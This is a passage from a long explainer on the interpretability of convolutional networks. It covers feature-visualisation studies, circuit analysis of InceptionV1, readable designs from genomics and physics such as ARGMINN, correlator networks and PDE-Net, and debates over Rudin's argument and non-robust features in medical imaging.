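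Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations as references, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the channel. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. When they saw only one reference picture, the figures were 65% and 73%. The feature visualisations were informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. This matters for the curve study, which relied heavily on feature visualisation, although it also used photographs, drawings and the weights.

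*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a similar task to compare nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 channels or similar units. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the modern networks did better than GoogLeNet, and the newest ones appeared to do worse.

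Researchers found the curve circuit in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which is one of the easier networks to interpret. The same amount of work on a modern network might not give equally good results.

Network Dissection found the most concepts in ResNet-152 and the fewest in AlexNet, which seems to conflict with the human tests. But it counts how many different concepts a layer matches, and a layer with more channels has more chances to match one. Relative to the number of channels, VGG-16 matched the most concepts. The human tests measure how predictable a typical unit is, which is closer to what a person reading the network channel by channel would care about.

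Even so, the task is fairly easy. The two photographs come from opposite ends of the channel's range, so a vague idea such as "something furry" may be enough to tell them apart. A participant could score 92% without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, to animals or to a particular shade of brown. The task also leaves out the middle of the range, where 3b:379 was hardest to interpret.

### Following concepts from layer to layer

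Reading weights by hand does not scale to a whole network, so some researchers measure how much one layer's concepts influence another's. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) start from the vector of all channel values at one position, so they don't have to interpret single channels. They then work out how much each position in the layer below contributed to that vector.

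Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and two positions below contributed (3, 0) and (0, 4). The method takes the dot product of each contribution with the final vector and divides it by the vector's squared length, which is 25. The shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64, which add up to 1. Repeating the calculation down to the pixels gives a map of the region that produced the vector in this image. Kim and colleagues call this map an instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF. Unlike the effective receptive field in the first section, it differs from image to image.

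They find concepts by collecting 50,000 of these vectors per layer and looking for common directions, using clustering or a sparse autoencoder. The iERFs show what each direction responds to, which is especially useful in transformers, where the pixels behind an activation can be far from its position. They then draw a graph whose links show how strongly a concept in one layer influences a concept in a later one. They tested several measures of this influence by adding and removing concepts, and Integrated Gradients, the saliency method mentioned earlier, was the most faithful.

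Kim and colleagues can use such a graph to show the main routes behind correct answers, mistakes and answers altered by adversarial noise in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and vision transformers. A link between "wheel" and "car" shows how strongly one influences the other, but not how the weights detect that the wheels are at the bottom, which the InceptionV1 car circuit does show. The method therefore helps more with explaining the decision than with explaining the mechanism.

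Another approach removes everything not needed for a particular answer. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scores the connections of AlexNet by their contribution to one class and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. To check the pruned circuit, the researchers put its value for the class into the full network's output and see whether the network still classifies the image correctly (Andrade, 2025). A typical class needed 5% of the connections to keep 85% of the original score. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so the circuit for one class could still contain about three million. Pruning narrows the search, but it leaves far more weights to examine than the curve circuit had.

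### How much of a network has anyone explained?

In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels "quite well", including about 80% of the 1,056 channels in early vision (the first five layers). By these figures, the team understood about 2,150 of the roughly 8,900 channels in later layers, or about a quarter.

The share of explained weights is much smaller. The handwritten curve network has 50,000 weights, equal to about 0.7% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million. This is the part that researchers have rebuilt by hand to show that their explanation works. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the handwritten weights imitate a circuit and are not a subset of the trained ones.

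We can also estimate an upper limit by counting a weight as explained if the channels at both of its ends are understood. About 0.7 million of the weights are in early vision. If 80% of the channels at each end are understood, 64% of these weights count as explained, or about 0.45 million. For the other 6.3 million weights, if a quarter of the channels at each end are understood, about 6% count as explained, or 0.4 million. The total is around 12% of the network's weights. The true figure is probably lower, because polysemantic channels and the ignored ReLUs complicate many of these connections, and *Zoom In* leaves many small weights unexplained even within the curve circuit.

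Both estimates treat all weights as equally important. If the small weights hardly affect the network's answers, the team had explained more than 12% of its behaviour. One could test this by deleting every unexplained weight and measuring the remaining accuracy. This test wouldn't work on the curve circuit alone, because the circuit stops at layer 3b and doesn't classify anything.

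## What could readable intermediate representations look like?

In some fields, a network can have intermediate channels whose values have a meaning defined in advance. Geneticists keep catalogues of the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to, and physicists know which quantities appear in their equations. Researchers interpreting InceptionV1's channels had to work out from pictures what each one responds to, with no list of correct answers to compare with.

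### A filter as a table of odds

DNA is a string built from four bases, written A, C, G and T. A network receives it as four channels, one per base, each with a 1 where its base occurs and a 0 everywhere else. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short patterns in the string, known as motifs. The exact bases in a motif usually vary, so biologists describe it by the probability of each base at each position.

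Take a motif whose most likely form is TATA. At every position, the expected base has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three has 0.1. In background DNA, we assume that each base has a probability of 0.25. The log-odds weight of a base is

w = log₂(probability in the motif / probability in the background)

This gives log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 for the expected base and log₂(0.1/0.25) = −1.32 for any other. The whole filter is a small table:

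```
position     1       2       3       4
A          -1.32    1.49   -1.32    1.49
C          -1.32   -1.32   -1.32   -1.32
G          -1.32   -1.32   -1.32   -1.32
T           1.49   -1.32    1.49   -1.32
```

Only one of the four channels is 1 at any position, so the convolution picks one weight from each column and adds them up. On the string GTATAC, the filter fits in three places:

| Bases under the filter | Matching bases | Score |
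|---|---|---|
| GTAT | 0 | −5.29 |
| TATA | 4 | 5.94 |
| ATAC | 0 | −5.29 |

The score of 5.94 means the motif is about 2^5.94 = 61 times as likely as background DNA to produce these four bases. For the other two windows, the background is about 39 times as likely as the motif to produce the bases. Every weight and output therefore has an exact meaning, and none depends on an unnamed channel in a layer below.

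The sum is also a reasonable model of the chemistry. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each position in a binding site contributes independently to binding strength, and cites evidence that this is a good approximation. A convolution fits this assumption because it adds one term per position.

We can also convert weights back to probabilities. In the table, 0.25 × 2^1.49 gives 0.7. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* applied a similar conversion to the first-layer filters of a trained network and recovered the known motifs of several transcription factors, including CTCF and SOX9.

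### Making filters learn whole motifs

Ordinary training doesn't require a filter to learn one complete motif. A network can detect a ten-base motif with one filter for the first five bases, another for the last five, and a second layer that checks whether the two halves are side by side. Each filter's table would then show only half of the motif.

Whether this happens depends partly on the architecture. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, varied the filter size and pooling in networks trained on artificial sequences. The first layer tended to learn partial motifs if the network was designed to assemble features in deeper layers, and whole motifs if the design made this difficult. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* uses one network of each kind. The shallow one takes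 the maximum over 50 positions right after the first layer, so later layers can't distinguish motif halves that are adjacent from halves that are 40 bases apart. The deep one passes the first layer's full output to a second convolution, which can distinguish them.

Limiting the later layers in this way might prevent a network from learning more complicated rules. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) found a less restrictive solution, replacing the function after the first convolution, usually a ReLU, with an exponential. On artificial sequences, this consistently produced more interpretable motifs than other common choices. According to *Correcting gradient-based interpretations*, the exponential works in both the shallow and the deep network.

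The TATA filter suggests why an exponential activation might help. A window with one wrong base scores 3.13, compared with 5.94 for a full match. After a ReLU, the full match is 1.9 times as strong as the near miss. If we instead raise 2 to the power of each score, the values become 61 and 8.8, so the full match is seven times as strong. (Networks use e instead of 2, which only changes the scale of the weights.) A filter that matches only part of a motif loses much of this advantage, so training should be more likely to produce one that matches the whole motif. The exponential is also easy to interpret here because it turns the log-odds back into odds.

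### Reading how motifs combine

Genes often respond to combinations of motifs, so a list of motifs is not enough to explain a prediction. Each unit in *ExplaiNN* has a single filter of 19 bases, an exponential activation, pooling and a small network that produces one number. The model's output is a simple weighted sum of these numbers, so a user can see how much each unit contributed.

A weighted sum can't represent every rule for combining motifs. Suppose a sequence is active if it contains motifs A and B, or C and D, but not if it contains only one motif from each pair. Let a, b, c and d be the contributions of the four motifs, and t the threshold for "active". The two active combinations require a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t, so all four contributions must add up to at least 2t. But A with C and B with D are inactive, which requires a + c < t and b + d < t, so the same total must be less than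 2t. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Tseng and colleagues give a version of this proof and note that some real proteins follow such a rule.

Their own network, ARGMINN, has two parts. The first is a single convolution, typically with 8 to 20 filters, trained with two extra penalties. One pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The other discourages filters from sharing the same stretch of DNA. At each position, it takes the most active filter and penalizes any other filter active nearby whose weights cover the same bases. Two filters can still split a long motif between them, as long as they don't overlap.

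The second part uses attention, which gives each position in the sequence a share of the total weight and uses those shares to average the information across positions. In most networks with several attention layers, later layers attend to the outputs of earlier ones, so it's hard to say what a high share refers to. But every attention layer in ARGMINN attends directly to the motif filters' outputs. A user can list the motifs and their locations by finding the positions with a share above 0.9 and checking which filters were active there.

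For the protein REST, such lists showed a two-part motif whose halves were either adjacent or about 9 to 14 bases apart, as biologists had already found. On artificial sequences that tested this kind of rule, ARGMINN classified 90.9% correctly and ExplaiNN classified 73.4% correctly.

ARGMINN's filters were also much cleaner than those of an ordinary convolutional network. On six artificial datasets with known motifs, it found each motif exactly once and nothing else. The ordinary network also found them all, but learned several repeatedly and produced 22 patterns that matched no relevant motif. The advantage was smaller on five real datasets, where ARGMINN produced nine such patterns and the ordinary network twelve. ARGMINN missed one relevant motif that the ordinary network found, but found several that the ordinary network missed.

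The effect on accuracy also depends on the data, as the following selection shows. "Open DNA" means stretches that proteins can reach.

| Data | ARGMINN | Ordinary network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 motif, artificial | 89.8% | 88.7% | 89.5% |
| REST motif, artificial | 88.3% | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| CTCF binding, real | 76.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| FOXA binding, real | 72.8% | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Open DNA in HL-60 cells, real | 75.3% | 76.0% | 76.9% |

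ARGMINN was the most accurate on all six artificial datasets. On the real ones, it was at most 0.7 points below the ordinary network. Tseng and colleagues attribute the gap to other informative signals in real DNA, such as the overall share of G and C, which a network restricted to motifs can't easily use. But ExplaiNN is also built around motifs, and it did better than ARGMINN on all five real datasets. The ordinary network was small, with three convolutions and the same number of first-layer filters as ARGMINN, so these results don't show how ARGMINN compares with the largest genomic models.

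### How much of ARGMINN is readable?

Tseng and colleagues describe the motifs as directly encoded in the weights, but they find them by running the test sequences through the network and, for each filter, averaging all the windows that activate it to at least half its maximum. These averages show what the filter responds to in practice, while the weights show how it does so. We expect the two to agree fairly well in a single layer, but the averages are evidence only about typical sequences.

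The attention layers are harder to interpret. After each one, a small network updates a memory of 128 unlabeled numbers, and the final prediction depends on this memory. The attention shares show which motifs the network attended to, but not the rule that turned them into a prediction. Researchers infer the rule from the motifs and spacings that recur across many sequences.

The motif locations that ARGMINN reports are also less reliable on real data. On the artificial sequences, 91% to 100% of its reported locations were correct, and it found 59% to 84% of the true ones. On real data, only 19% to 33% of its reported locations overlapped a place where an experiment had found a bound protein, and it found less than 4% of those places. These figures may be low partly because the experiment detects many proteins that have nothing to do with the prediction. However, a conventional search program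 using ARGMINN's motifs was more precise on all four real datasets. Tseng and colleagues prefer a comparison that ranks the locations by confidence, in which ARGMINN generally did better.

Two other experiments support the explanation more strongly. In the first, the researchers attacked an ordinary network that recognised the SPI1 motif with 88% accuracy. When they wrote sequences that lacked the motif but contained fragments that strongly activated the network's filters, its accuracy fell to 55%. When they took sequences with the motif and added fragments that suppressed the filters, it fell to 48%. They could not easily construct similar attacks on ARGMINN, because a fragment generally has to be a real motif to strongly activate one of its filters.

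In the second, they created new DNA by inserting ARGMINN's motifs into inactive sequences according to its spacing rules. Borzoi, a separately trained model, predicted that the new sequences would be far more open in a line of liver cells than the inactive ones, and about as open as naturally open DNA. Like the handwritten curve detectors, this shows that people can use the explanation to build something that works, although the sequences have so far been tested only with other models, not in cells.

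### Channels that measure correlations

In physics, a channel can measure a quantity that researchers already use. *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks* (Miles, Bohrdt and colleagues, 2020) studied snapshots of particles on a square grid. Each site holds a particle with spin up, a particle with spin down, or nothing (a hole), so the image has three channels of zeros and ones. The network's task was to identify which of two theories had produced a simulated snapshot.

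Physicists describe such data with correlators, which measure how often certain particles appear together in a certain arrangement. A correlator's order is the number of sites it involves. An ordinary convolution followed by a ReLU can depend on several orders at once, and the network's weights don't separate them. Miles and colleagues therefore removed the ReLU and computed a separate map for each order. For a filter with weights f and an image S, the first two are

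C₁ = Σₐ f(a) · S(a)

C₂ = Σ f(a) · f(b) · S(a) · S(b), over all pairs of different entries a and b

Here a stands for both a place under the filter and a type of particle. Suppose that a filter has a weight of 2 for "up on the left", 3 for "down on the right", and 0 for everything else:

| Left site | Right site | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | 5 | 6 |
| Up | Up | 2 | 0 |
| Hole | Down | 3 | 0 |

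The second-order map is positive only when both particles are present. A computer doesn't need to go through all the pairs, because C₂ = ½(C₁² − Σ f(a)² · S(a)). For the first row, this is ½(25 − 13) = 6. The network can therefore compute C₂ from two ordinary convolutions, one with the weights and one with their squares. Similar formulas give the higher orders.

The network averages each map over the whole snapshot, which gives one number per filter and order. Two 3×3 filters and four orders give eight numbers, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of them. The network has 54 weights in its filters and nine in its classifier. The training penalises large filter weights to keep the patterns simple and forces all filter weights to be positive, which lowered accuracy by about two points.

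Miles and colleagues found that this small network matched ordinary convolutional networks on the simulated snapshots. Accuracy rose quickly up to the fourth order and then levelled off. To find out which of the eight numbers mattered, they retrained only the classifier, starting with a penalty strong enough to hold all its weights at zero and gradually weakening it. The fourth-order weights were the first to become non-zero, and they accounted for almost all of the accuracy.

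### What a physicist sees in the filters

This network's intermediate layer shows small arrangements of four particles, each with a number for how strongly it counts. Without holes, the spins tend to alternate like the colours of a chessboard. In one of the two theories, a moving hole shifts the spins along its path by one site and leaves a trail of neighbouring spins that point the same way. One filter picked out pieces of this trail, and the other picked out small irregularities that are unusual in that theory, such as a single flipped spin. The network had therefore mainly learned to recognise one theory, and assigned snapshots to the other when they didn't fit.

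The exact weights differed between training runs, but the filters were reasonably consistent, and one L-shaped pattern appeared in some form in nearly every network. Some of the other patterns don't follow obviously from the usual picture of the theories, and Miles and colleagues suggest looking for them in experiments. So channels with a fixed definition don't restrict the network to patterns that physicists already expect, because the definition fixes the kind of quantity and the network learns the particular arrangement in training.

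A fourth-order channel can still be hard to read. There are 126 ways to choose four sites from nine, and each site can be in one of three states, so one channel can combine 126 × 81 = 10,206 arrangements. In practice, people can read it because most filter weights are close to zero and a few arrangements dominate.

The readable filters also revealed a failure. When Miles and colleagues used real snapshots, the network relied only on how many particles were missing and ignored how they were arranged. Their microscope could detect only one type of spin at a time, so sites holding the other type looked empty, and the researchers were unsure how many holes there really were. An ordinary network could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

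The small filters also can't measure relationships between distant sites. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) argues that the convolutional structure makes global or hidden order hard to detect, and uses a transformer instead.

### Filters that take derivatives

Correlator networks give channels a meaning by changing the nonlinear step. *PDE-Net* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2018) instead restricts the filters. It learns how a physical quantity changes over time, using filters that must approximate derivatives, such as the slope or curvature of a temperature profile.

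A few sums determine which derivative a filter computes. Let q(k) be the weight at distance k from the centre, u a smooth quantity and h the distance between measurements. Expanding u around the centre gives

Σ q(k) · u(x + kh) = u · Σ q(k) + h · u′ · Σ k · q(k) + (h²/2) · u″ · Σ k² · q(k) + …

For the weights −1, 0, 1, the three sums are 0, 2 and 0, so only the term with the slope u′ remains, apart from the higher terms. These weights are one row of the edge filter from the first section. For 1, −2, 1, the sums are 0, 0 and 2, which leaves the term with the curvature u″. PDE-Net fixes some of these sums and leaves the rest of the filter to training, which can make the filter more accurate without turning it into a different derivative.

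Heat spreading along a bar gives a simple example. The network has one derivative channel, for curvature, and adds 0.25 times its value to the current temperature:

```
temperature now         0     0    10     0     0
curvature channel       0    10   -20    10     0
temperature next        0   2.5     5   2.5     0
```

The curvature channel shows where the temperature is lower or higher than its surroundings. The mixing weight of 0.25 represents how fast heat spreads for this time step and spacing. In most of the networks so far, the mixing weights remained unexplained even when we understood the spatial filter perfectly. Here they are the coefficients of an equation, and a physicist can compare them with measured values.

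This works only because the task is to predict a quantity's next state from its present state and its derivatives, repeating the same step over time. A weight that connects the curvature of an image's brightness to the answer "dog" has no comparable meaning. Long and colleagues also tested the network on simulated data, for which they knew the correct equation.

### Do scientists still need the convolutions?

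If researchers already know the right quantities, they can sometimes measure them directly. Spielman and Zwolak do this for the solitons mentioned in the first section. They fit a simple curve to each dip in the gas's density, once for the upper half of the cloud and once for the lower half, and give the fitted depth, width, position and shape to their additive model. The model's task is to sort images with a single dip into three types.

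The model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the three types) of 92.2%. Adding transformed copies of the rarest type to the training data raised this to 94.3%. A simple convolutional network reached 78.3%, and one designed for solitons reached 87.0%. A user can plot how the model's score depends on each measurement. For example, a greater depth in the upper half strongly raises the score for a "partial" soliton, while the position in the lower half hardly affects it, as expected from the physics.

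Spielman and Zwolak answer the question of whether machine learning can be explainable with a "resounding yes". But the comparison favours the additive model, because an earlier program had assigned the types using parameters from the same kind of fit. The convolutional networks had to learn from the pixels a distinction that was already nearly explicit in the additive model's inputs. The test set also contained only 27 images of the rarest type, and Spielman and Zwolak expect that convolutional networks would improve with much more data.

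Their other example supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. They reconstruct the laser light behind a cloud of atoms as a sum of a few dozen template images. A physicist can recognise the average beam in the templates, or the rings caused by a speck of dust. A more complicated neural network reduced the error only slightly and was harder to interpret. It also took much more work to develop, including tests of more than 100 combinations of settings.

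### Filters written as rules

Logic provides another kind of definition. If every input to a filter is either on or off, and so is its output, we can write the filter as a rule. Take a 2×2 patch of black-and-white pixels with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. A filter subtracts the left column from the right:

b + d − a − c

If the output is on only when this sum is 2, the filter is equivalent to a single rule: "b and d are on, and a and c are off". If a sum of 1 is also enough, it takes four rules, any one of which turns the output on:

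- b is on, and a and c are off.
- d is on, and a and c are off.
- b and d are on, and a is off.
- b and d are on, and c is off.

The rules are exact but not always shorter than the weights. The 3×3 edge filter from the first section needs 15 rules when its inputs are black-and-white pixels and any positive sum switches it on. Most people would find "subtract the left column from the right" easier to remember.

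Two kinds of network use such rules. The convolutional Tsetlin machine, introduced by Granmo and colleagues in 2019, learns them directly. Each rule lists pixels that must be on or off in a patch, and it counts as a vote for or against a class if any patch in the image satisfies it. The truth-table networks of Benamira and colleagues instead learn small filters with on-or-off inputs and outputs. After training, a computer tries every possible input to each filter and records the results in a table, which it can then simplify into rules.

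The second method works only if each filter has few inputs. A filter with nine inputs has a truth table of 2⁹ = 512 rows, which is easy to list. In the first section's example layer, which has 256 input channels, each filter has 2,304 inputs, so its table would have 2²³⁰⁴ rows. Truth-table networks therefore have to limit which channels a filter can combine, which restricts the mixing that makes ordinary networks hard to read.

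Even short rules can be too numerous to follow. Accurate Tsetlin machines for handwritten digits have used thousands of rules per digit. A person can check any one of them and list the rules that voted on a particular image. But a rule such as "these seven pixels are on and those twelve are off" has no obvious name, and understanding the classifier requires knowing how thousands of votes tend to combine. In a network with several layers, deep rules take the outputs of earlier rules as inputs, so their meaning again depends on all the earlier ones they build on.

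### Separate networks for colour and texture

For ordinary photographs, a designer can at least control what kind of information reaches each part of the network. Dimas, Cholopoulou and Iakovidis (2023), in *E pluribus unum interpretable convolutional neural networks*, split an image into four versions based on theories of human vision:

- light against dark
- coarse against fine texture
- blue against yellow
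- green against red

The two colour versions come from a standard colour space designed to match human perception. The other two come from a fixed wavelet transform of the brightness. The light–dark version keeps only broad structures, at an eighth of the original resolution in each direction, and the texture version keeps only the finest detail.

Each version goes into its own convolutional network, which outputs a number between −1 and 1. The sign shows which of two classes the number supports. The final score is the sum of the four numbers, and the four networks train together. In a made-up example, a user checking a photograph of a skin lesion sees 0.7 for green–red, 0.4 for texture, −0.2 for light–dark and 0.1 for blue–yellow, which add up to 1.0 in favour of "malignant". The user can also see which regions activated each network.

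Dimas and colleagues call this design EPU-CNN and report that it classifies at least as well as comparable ordinary networks on a range of datasets, including several medical ones. It can use almost any existing convolutional network as a component and doesn't require concept labels.

But the names describe the inputs to the four networks, not what the networks detect. The light–dark input is a blurred black-and-white photograph, in which a person could often still recognise the object. The network's score might depend on the lesion's outline or size, or on the dark corners of the image, and the explanation would be "light–dark" in each case. The convolutions inside each of the four networks are as opaque as before.

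Adding the scores also has the limitation we saw with ExplaiNN. If red lesions are dangerous when their texture is coarse, and brown lesions are dangerous when their texture is fine, no sum of a colour score and a texture score can express the rule. A network that combined colour and texture earlier could learn it, but a user could no longer separate their contributions.

### Comparing the designs

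The table applies the three questions from the first section to the designs described here.

| Design | What does a channel respond to? | How do its weights produce the response? | How do the layers produce the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN | A DNA motif | One weight for each base and position | Attention shows which motifs mattered, but not the exact rule |
| Correlator network | Arrangements of a stated number of particles | Products of filter weights | A weighted sum of eight averages |
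| PDE-Net | A derivative of a physical quantity | Sums of the weights determine which derivative | An equation, applied repeatedly |
| Rule-based networks | A pattern of on and off inputs | An exact rule or table | Exact, but often too many rules to follow |
| EPU-CNN | Unknown | Unknown | A sum of four named contributions |

Correlator networks and PDE-Net come closest to letting us answer all three questions. EPU-CNN lets us answer only the question about the decision, as concept scores and prototypes mostly do. EPU-CNN is the only design in the table made for ordinary colour photographs, and it also reveals the least about its convolutions.

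Scattering coefficients also have exact definitions and work on photographs. But a definition is more useful if it corresponds to something people in the field already reason about. A biologist who sees the CTCF motif can look up the protein, find out what else it does and design an experiment.

### Why photographs are harder

Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that readable networks are still hard to build for very general problems, and say that a narrower task makes it possible to restrict the computation. The scientific examples have several advantages over photographs.

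In DNA and spin data, the inputs already carry meaning. A 1 in the T channel means that the base is T, and a 1 in the "up" channel means that a particle has spin up. In a photograph, a brightness of 140 could belong to a feather, a cloud or a car, and the same feather has a different brightness in the shade. DNA also has far fewer possible local patterns. There are about a million possible strings of ten bases, whereas a 3×3 patch of pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 5 × 10²¹ possible versions.

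The patterns are also short enough for one layer to cover. Motif filters are typically 10 to 19 bases wide, and the correlator network's filters cover nine sites, so the first convolution can do most of the recognition and the designer doesn't have to name a hierarchy of intermediate parts. A bird's wing, by contrast, can cover thousands of pixels and appear at any size or angle, so an ordinary network recognizes it through many layers, starting with edges and curves.

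Larger filters would not solve this problem. A 10×10 filter in a correlator network would give about 318 million arrangements of four sites, compared with 10,206 for the 3×3 filter. Miles and colleagues can justify small filters because they expect the relevant correlations between particles to extend over only a few sites at the temperatures in these experiments. There is no similar reason to think a wing can be recognised from a few neighbouring pixels.

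Finally, scientists can check what a network has learned against outside evidence. Tseng and colleagues compared their filters with a database of human motifs, and a physicist can compare a learned coefficient with a measured one. For photographs, the closest equivalents are lists of labelled objects, parts and textures. People chose these categories because they are familiar, and a classifier need not use them. If a channel matches nothing on such a list, we can't tell whether it has learned something meaningless or a useful visual pattern that nobody has named.

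## Does every convolution need to be interpretable?

None of the accurate photograph classifiers described so far has convolutions that a person can read all the way from the pixels to the answer. How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the network. Suppose a ProtoPNet sorts mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) into benign and malignant. In a new mammogram, it finds a bright patch that resembles a stored patch showing a mass with a spiky outline, which radiologists regard as suspicious. This similarity contributes 3.6 of the 5.0 points for "malignant". A doctor can check the addition and compare the two patches, but can't check why the encoder gave them similar vectors.

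### The case for reading the encoder

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She is concerned with decisions about matters like health and prison, and she mainly objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model, because the two models may use different features even if they nearly always agree. She gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A simple model that approximates a more complicated formula could pick up that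 correlation.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither can explain why the network would prefer one answer to the other.

We can extend this argument to the encoder:

1. People should not rely on a high-stakes decision unless they can check the reasons for it.
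2. If an explanation leaves out part of the computation, people can't use it to find errors in that part.
3. The explanations that today's interpretable image classifiers provide leave out most of the encoder.

It would follow that the encoder has to be readable too, but Rudin does not claim this. She calls ProtoPNet interpretable because its prototypes and weighted similarities are the model's actual computations. That is true of the last few steps, but a similarity score, like the husky maps, doesn't explain why there is a match.

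The second premise is too strong. If the network matched the spiky mass with a metal clip, the doctor would see that something had gone wrong without inspecting any filters. An encoder error stays hidden only when the result looks sensible, as it can with leakage in concept scores and with misaligned prototypes. So the argument depends on how often an encoder produces sensible-looking results for bad or unrecognisable reasons.

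### Useful patterns that people can't see

Suppose a faint checkerboard covers 10,000 pixels of every mammogram. On malignant films, it adds 1 to the brightness of the white squares and subtracts 1 from the black ones. On benign films, it does the opposite. If brightness also varies randomly by about 20 levels from pixel to pixel, nobody will see the checkerboard. But a filter that adds up the white squares and subtracts the black ones will give about 10,000 for a malignant film and −10,000 for a benign one. The random variation in this sum is only about 20 × √10,000 = 2,000, so its sign will almost always distinguish the two. Changing every pixel by just 2 levels could reverse the pattern and therefore the sign of the sum.

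Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define this kind of pattern precisely. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

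E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

The checkerboard has a usefulness of about 0.98, which an adversary can change to −0.98. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like this useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered a training set and relabelled it:

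1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked another class, such as "cat".
2. They added noise too weak for a person to notice, designed to make an ordinary trained network classify the photograph as a cat.
3. They labelled the photograph "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

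The training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the noise had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs. The researchers picked each new label at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, labelling every dog a cat, for instance. A network that learned from the visible content in the second version would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong.

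| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the noise must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help classify them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh later found that traces of visible features in the noise could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Such traces can't explain the accuracy in the last row, where visible features point to the wrong class.

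In another experiment, they tried to filter the patterns out. They used a network trained to resist adversarial noise. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until this network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values as for the photograph. A new network trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and also resisted the noise. When they built the images from an ordinary network's values instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So which patterns a network learns to use depends a lot on which ones are in its training data.

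Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to it and meaningful to people. This goes further than the argument about omitted layers. Even a complete and correct description of the checkerboard filter would not give a doctor a recognisable reason, although a heat map could cover exactly the right mass. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, measures plausibility, which is agreement with what experts would point to, separately from fidelity, which is agreement with how the model reached its output.

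Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. Some adversarial noise doesn't use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features" and describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans.

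*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is more optimistic about reading non-robust features. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but accompany something visible, while others respond to artefacts unrelated to the visible object. On a mammogram, the first kind of pattern might be a fine texture along the edge of a mass, and the second a trace left by one hospital's scanner. Both may look equally random when pictured, but knowing which channels respond to a pattern, and what else activates those channels, could help to tell the two kinds apart.

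### Treating the encoder as an instrument

Doctors already rely on many things that they can't explain. A hospital can test a radiologist's eyesight with a chart without knowing which brain cells recognise the letters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that we can be justified in trusting the result of a computer simulation whose computation we can't follow, if a reliable process produced it. They included testing and past performance among the ways to establish reliability.

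On this view, an encoder is like any other instrument, and nobody has to read its filters if its concept scores or matches are right often enough. Rudin and colleagues partly agree, saying that interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can verify the output afterwards, as with a computer-drawn outline of the heart's chambers. They also make an exception for a fully reliable model whose explanation would be trivial, such as one that finds no lesion in a mammogram. But that explanation is trivial only if there really is no lesion, so this exception depends on how we know that the model is reliable.

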